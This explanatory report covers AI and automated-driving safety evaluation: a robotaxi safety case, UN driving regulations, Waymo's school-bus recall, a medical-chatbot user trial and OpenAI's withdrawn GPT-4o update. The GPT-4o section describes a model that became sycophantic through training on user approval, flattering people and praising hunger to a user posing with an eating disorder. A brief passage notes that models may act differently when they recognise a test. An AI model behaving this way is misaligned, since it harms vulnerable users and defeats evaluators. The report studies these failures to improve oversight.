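Testers repeat 20 versions on a track with a real car and a dummy child. A car's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. The simulator assumed a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, which gives 19.3 metres. The real car decelerates at only 4.6 and needs 21.0 metres, so it would have stopped 0.7 metres past the point where the simulated child was crossing.

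The engineers correct the brake model and rerun every wet-road simulation. Using the 20 track tests to correct an assumption behind many more simulated tests is much more useful than adding 20 passes to the total. But the track tests validate only what they measure. The dummy moves along a rail and never turns back for a dropped bag, so the simulator could still model children's movements incorrectly, even if it now models braking correctly.

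**Real-world tests.** With a safety driver on board, the car encounters 40 stopped school buses and handles them all correctly. This is weak evidence about how often it fails, since a car that failed 7% of the time would pass all 40 about one time in 18. The drives are more useful for finding situations missing from the catalogue. At one stop, for example, the bus driver waves waiting cars past while the lights are still flashing.

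The auditor asks what happened to the 40 simulated failures and finds a good record of each, but also learns that the team reruns the bus scenarios only after changing the code for buses. A change elsewhere in the code could affect the same behaviour, so the manufacturer agrees to rerun the scenarios before every release.

**In-service monitoring.** Months later, a car pulls away from a bus that has been stationary for 90 seconds, while the longest stop in the catalogue was 60 seconds. The engineers add longer stops and run the scenario in the simulator again. Lujan Tutusaus and Flix Viñas describe a common database that could collect such reports, so that other manufacturers would also learn from them.

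### The safety case

The manufacturer combines these results in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft that UNECE's working party adopted in January 2026 used a competent and careful human driver as the standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

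Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the required contents as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures by which it controls risk throughout the vehicle's life. Part of the invented manufacturer's case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
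|---|---|---|
| The car stops for a school bus and stays stopped | 3,600 simulated versions | A stop longer than any in the catalogue |
| The simulator is accurate enough | Braking distances from the track | Children who behave unlike the simulated ones |
| Updates will not break this behaviour | Audit of the rule for rerunning tests | An update that skips the rule |
| The manufacturer will notice if one does | Monitoring plan and past reports | A failure that the car records as normal driving |

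The argument has to explain why these claims together support the conclusion that the car is safe around school buses. Another 10,000 simulations would strengthen the first claim but could not make up for a simulator that models the car's brakes incorrectly. A well-written safety case makes that flaw visible to reviewers.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the UN drafting group told the vehicle forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft prescribes no single performance metric. This approach makes sense for a technology that is changing quickly, as it does in NIST's framework and the EU code.

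The drawback is that much depends on the reviewer. Two competent assessors could read the same safety case and disagree about whether 3,600 versions are enough, and the manufacturer knows far more about its system than either of them. China's planned mandatory national standard would partly address this. It keeps the UN's combination of pillars but adds uniform test scenarios, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). Regulators could use these scenarios to compare manufacturers.

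### Legal status in December 2026

There are two UN regulations, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Their technical requirements are similar, but their legal effects differ.

| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1998 | 1958 |
| Status | Adopted on 24 June 2026 | Draft; in force from late January 2027 at the earliest |
| Effect | Countries start their own process to adopt all or part of it | Participating countries recognise each other's approvals |
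| Who reviews the safety case | An assessor that the country designates | A type-approval authority |

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says the rules take effect in January 2027, but for Regulation 185 this is conditional. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months.

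The global regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. UNECE official Francois Guichard named Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as supporters in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Their support does not commit them to a date for adopting the regulation. NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

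The document meant to explain how to interpret both regulations is also a draft. The vehicle forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records that in September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Until governments fix this, different authorities could demand different things from a manufacturer.

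### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because some had driven past stopped school buses. The UN regulations did not apply to Waymo, but the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows unusually clearly how monitoring found a fault that earlier testing had not prevented.

Waymo's cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that release, the feature could make a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on to avoid blocking it, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this problem before, and neither it nor the new prediction method necessarily looked dangerous by itself.

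Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then passed it too early. The company's field monitoring identified the event. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release, and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to conduct a formal recall, and filed the report eight days later.

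Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions, so statistics on deaths and injuries would not have revealed it. A long road test could also have missed it. If each car drove 150 miles a day for two months, the 12 citations equal one per 2.3 million miles, and a million-mile test would have produced none about 65% of the time. The true failure rate was probably higher, since police don't see every illegal pass, but the failure was clearly rare per mile. It was much more common per school bus encountered, so a scenario test is the better tool once testers know what to look for.

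The recall report does not describe the tests Waymo ran before the August release, so it is unclear whether the company lacked a suitable test scenario or had one that the software passed. In either case, Waymo released an update with a fault in a situation that American drivers would expect a car to handle.

People outside the company also found the problem. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and that NHTSA cited a media report when it opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes. Cameras on buses are valuable evidence because they don't depend on the car's own judgement, and the car may not record a mistake if its software classifies an illegal pass as moving out of the way.

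The school district's records also cast doubt on the remedy. Five of the 19 cases happened after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the fix, but Waymo had finished updating the fleet two weeks before another violation on 1 December, which CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later opened an investigation that covers a further incident in Austin on 12 January 2026.

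Waymo had validated the fix before deploying it. The later cases may have had a different cause, but they show why a manufacturer should keep investigating after a repair. Waymo updated the last car 56 days after the first known event, which is quick for a vehicle recall but still a long time for children to be at risk when getting off a bus.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

This method is hard to copy for general-purpose models, mainly because they have no bounded operating domain. A robotaxi's catalogue can be incomplete, but its engineers know that it should contain roads, weather and people. If the car meets fog it was not designed for, it can pull over. Users can ask a general-purpose model about almost anything, so nobody can list the situations it should handle or reliably recognise when it is outside them.

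A company can restore some of the boundary when it builds a product. An airline, for example, could limit its chatbot to fares and bookings and pass other requests to a person. It could then make a safety case for the chatbot, using a catalogue of customer requests in place of road scenarios. The developer of the underlying model would have to make a narrower argument, such as that the model cannot carry out a particular kind of cyberattack.

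Checking the simulator against real-world results is the part of the UN approach that best applies to other AI systems. When researchers replaced simulated airline customers with people, the chatbot's success rate fell, much as the hypothetical robotaxi needed more road to stop than its simulator predicted. Developers who test with simulated users should repeat a sample of conversations with real ones, correct the simulator and run the tests again. The correction will be less dependable than one for brakes because a language model, unlike brakes, may behave differently if it recognises a test, and some of its users will be trying to make it fail.

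RAND's mileage calculation applies only partly to language models. The formula works for conversations as well as miles, but RAND could compare automated cars with the known death rate from human driving. Nobody has a comparable figure for the harm done by bad advice per million conversations, let alone for rare catastrophes. Monitoring is also harder, because a school bus camera can record an automated car's mistake and the bus driver can report it, while a criminal who gets useful help from a model has every reason not to report it.

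The gap between cars and general-purpose AI may narrow because some driving systems are becoming harder to understand. Some manufacturers now use end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan warned UNECE's drafting group in October 2026 that it is difficult to see how such systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the cause of an accident. Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus fault to a change in one function that set off another. With an end-to-end system, they might have known only that the new version passed more buses than the old one.

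The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's management processes, so that regulators wouldn't have to reapprove the model after every update. They probably couldn't keep up if they did. But the August release is a good reason to make the manufacturer rerun the whole catalogue of scenarios each time, including those its engineers are sure the update can't affect.

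## Two cases in which evaluation methods disagreed

In the robotaxi example, engineers could settle a disagreement between the simulator and the track by measuring the car's stopping distance. Disagreements about chatbots are usually harder to settle because the methods measure different things. In two well-documented cases, several methods gave favourable results despite a serious problem. In the first, language models did far better on medical exam questions and with simulated patients than with real people. In the second, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that trial users liked but some expert testers had doubts about, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

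### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem, using data collected from 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. The preprint appeared in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026.

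Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined that they were the patient in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Most did this for two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. This was an uplift study because it compared people who used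 a chatbot with people who didn't.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time. In every group of people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5% and 44.2%.

Bean and colleagues' abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's. That is accurate for the course of action, where the differences were not statistically significant. For naming conditions, it understates the gap, because the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of success. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, those odds imply that about 47% of the control group did.

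Each person gave two answers, but the significance tests treated the 600 answers in each group as if they came from 600 people. Even if everyone had gotten either both answers right or both wrong, the margins of error would be only about 40% wider, and the control group would still be clearly ahead.

The gap between the models alone and the people using them is harder to interpret. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists five has more chances to be right, so some of the 60-point gap in identifying conditions could come from the scoring. The gap was about 13 points for the course of action, which allowed only one answer.

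#### Where the right answer got lost

By searching the conversations for relevant conditions, the researchers could see roughly where things went wrong:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model names one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Average number of relevant conditions in the person's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

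The models did worse in conversation partly because people left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two other people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person who got the correct advice had said the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues rightly present this as inconsistency, but a doctor would also have asked how the headache started.

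People then failed to use much of the information from the chatbots. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. In people's final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were relevant, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

#### What the cheaper methods predicted

MedQA is a widely used benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions from their scenarios and compared each model's scores with the results of the people who used it. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. Their scores were largely uncorrelated with people's success rates, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

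Simulated patients came closer to the average result but predicted the details badly. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, using the same scenarios and chatbots. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time, much better than people did. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten were right or all ten were wrong about the course of action.

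Simulated patients' scores were a poor predictor of which scenarios people found hard. For the course of action, people scored only two to three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated.

The evidence that both methods overrated the chatbots is stronger than the evidence that they couldn't predict which scenarios would cause trouble. Each correlation uses only ten scenarios per model, and MedQA had only six questions on tinnitus, so one more correct answer would raise the tinnitus score by 17 points. The researchers also added the tests without people after preregistering the trial, or publicly committing to its design and analysis in advance.

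A hospital that had used only these two methods would have seen encouraging results from both. Neither method included real people, who may forget to mention a symptom or ignore good advice, so a third exam or another 300 simulated patients would probably have been just as encouraging.

Better simulations may still be useful for finding faults early. *SIM-UT* (2026) built simulated users from real conversations with medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, and local teams checked them. *SIM-UT* concludes that this reduces failures that reach real users, but live monitoring is still necessary. In India, Claude models played the patient, ran the chatbot and graded its replies, so the grader could easily have shared the chatbot's mistakes.

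#### Newer models

The trial's three models are now old. Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may also talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about made-up symptoms. But lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the trial's results, since the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario. To improve on these results, a newer model would have to get more information out of people or explain its advice better.

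There is good evidence that chatbots can get more information from users. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users who reported their own symptoms to five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information. On average, those four were about 28% more accurate at including the clinician's diagnosis in a list of five possibilities.

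However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than what people concluded from it, and they had no comparison group without a chatbot. If people choose among five suggestions as badly as Bean's participants chose among two, they could lose much of that gain.

Recent models don't reliably ask people questions before giving medical advice unless told to. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tried four scenarios on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. Each scenario began with a vague message, such as one from someone who had been vomiting and suspected food poisoning. In nine of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the person had answered any questions. No model did this when given a short instruction to ask questions first.

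The person with suspected food poisoning turned out to be a diabetic who had skipped insulin, which can be an emergency. None of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication without the instruction, and only one did with it. The instruction therefore fixed the order of the conversation but often didn't fix the most important omission. The study is a small demonstration, but it tests the stage at which many of Bean's participants went wrong.

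Other written tests of newer systems disagree with each other. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health service failed to send 52% of emergencies to the emergency department. That figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the service made no such errors in 128 responses.

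In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same emergency cases to six other models. With the original prompt, which required a one-letter answer from four options and didn't allow questions, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time. When the cases were written like patient messages, the rate was 50% if the models could reply freely and 21% if they had to answer with a letter.

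All the errors in free replies were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency". So even two versions of one benchmark can disagree because of how graders convert advice into a score.

In a Google study at one hospital, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Zero safety stops among 98 patients is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%, and the study had no comparison group.

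Chatbots can help people with more medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. None of these newer studies makes the same comparison for the general public, so it is unclear whether today's chatbots would help Bean's participants.

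### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with lines praising hunger.

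OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the review before release. The company wrote this account itself, after the outcome was known, but much of it is unflattering.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Waymo's school-bus fault similarly came from a change that caused trouble only in combination with an existing feature.

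#### What the review found

The update went through several kinds of evaluation:

| Stage | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, using fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Expert spot checks | How the model seems to experienced staff who spend time talking to it | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
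| Small live comparison (A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also runs red-teaming exercises, but only for the most advanced models and risky new products. It does not say whether it ran one for this update.

None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

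OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' vague misgivings were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday, two days after the release finished, monitoring of early use and feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the unwanted behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even in those few days, many people could have used the faulty version, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

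#### Why the users' approval was weak evidence

OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the update and to evaluate it. A model that had learned to get approval by flattering people would do well on this test. The live comparison was therefore good evidence that users liked the model, but almost no evidence about whether they liked it because it flattered them.

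People can also be pleased with a system that isn't helping them. In Bean's trial, participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they were worse at naming relevant conditions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in the quality of several models' medical answers, while ten laypeople rated all the models favourably. The sample is tiny, but the result is unsurprising. People often ask a chatbot for advice because they can't judge the answer themselves.

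#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of indirect measurements or experts' impressions, even when an A/B test looks good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, improve its other evaluations and announce even small updates. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

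The sycophancy evaluations are probably the most useful of these changes, because they let the company directly measure something it previously judged by impression. The promise to act on experts' impressions matters too, but OpenAI did not say how strong an objection must be to prompt action or who judges it.

OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models before release and comment on them. This would add little if OpenAI again counted only approval, since volunteers may be even easier to please than other users. Written comments would be more useful, because users complained about the flattery in their own words soon after the release, even though it had not been visible in the totals from the live comparison.

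Restoring the old model removed the faulty version, but the changes to the review process are harder to assess. If later models flatter people less, the reason could be better training rather than the new review process. Stronger evidence would be a record of the updates that OpenAI delayed because of experts' doubts and what its investigations found.

### Deciding when methods conflict

Finding the problem in the medical trial required a different kind of study, with real people and a comparison group, because exam scores and simulated patients would not have revealed it however they were weighted. OpenAI already had a warning from testers who were able to notice the problem, but it gave more weight to a test that could not detect it. A sycophancy benchmark, which OpenAI lacked, could have measured what made the testers uneasy, but OpenAI could have acted on their warning without one.

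#### Is this only hindsight?

Somebody has doubts before almost any failure, and people forget the doubts that turned out to be wrong. If OpenAI's testers feel that most updates are slightly off, their warning about this one was very weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI does not say how often they objected to updates that turned out to be fine.

Suppose a company considers 1,000 updates, of which 50 are seriously sycophantic and the rest are sound. Its experts object to 60% of the sycophantic updates and 10% of the other 950. That makes 30 sycophantic updates and 95 sound ones, so an update they object to has a 24% chance of being seriously sycophantic. A manager who released such an update anyway would be right about three times out of four.

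The objection is therefore right that a bad outcome doesn't prove the warning was decisive. But the company could spend a few days testing specifically for sycophancy before deciding whether to release the update. If that test finds 80% of sycophantic updates, the delay is worthwhile whenever a bad release would do more than about five times as much harm as the delay. That is probably the case for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

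Good results from the live comparison should not reassure the manager. If users like sycophantic updates as often as sound ones, their approval leaves the chance that this update is sycophantic at 24%. If they like sycophantic updates more often, their approval raises that chance slightly.

OpenAI could have worked out before the release that the live comparison could not resolve the experts' concern. It already knew that sycophancy was a risk, that no release evaluation measured it, and that the update rewarded users' approval more than before.

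#### The cost of a veto

The simplest way to keep a warning like this one from being lost is to let any single method block a release. The maximum rule in NIST's ARIA pilot would work this way if it had a pass mark. But each added method then brings its own false alarms.

Suppose the same company uses five methods, and each objects to 10% of sound updates, independently of the others. Only the experts can notice sycophancy, and they catch it 60% of the time. The other four methods treat a sycophantic update like a sound one. A targeted test, if the company runs it, detects 80% of sycophantic updates and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. Three possible rules would give these results:

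| Rule | Sycophantic updates stopped | Sound updates stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if at least three of the five methods object | 3% | 1% |
| Stop if any method objects | 74% | 41% |
| If any method objects, run the targeted test and stop if the update fails | 59% | 2% |

The majority rule is nearly useless here because the four methods that can't detect the problem outvote the one that can. If any single method could veto an update, the company would stop about 37 of the 50 sycophantic updates, but also 389 of the 950 sound ones. Its managers would soon look for ways around the rule. They might choose testers who rarely object, and testers might keep quiet about a vague doubt if they knew that raising it would end months of work.

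Under the third rule, an objection only delays the release, so testers can reasonably raise a doubt they can't yet explain. The company would still catch most of the sycophantic updates and lose only about 19 sound ones, but it would have to delay 426 updates, which could be expensive if each delay lasted weeks. The rule also depends on choosing a test that could confirm the objection, because another week of counting thumbs-up ratings would clear nearly every update.

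A strict veto makes more sense when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and when the method rarely raises a false alarm. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it could not take back instructions for a biological weapon once a user had them.

Medical advice falls somewhere in between, since a company can correct its chatbot but can't undo the harm to someone who stayed at home with a brain haemorrhage. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any release for patient care. Such testing can be fast enough even when models change every few months, since the researchers collected all their data in under eight weeks. Participants were paid £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Doctors' and researchers' time would add much more to the cost, but a company that already had the scenarios and the scoring could afford to repeat such a trial for each major model.
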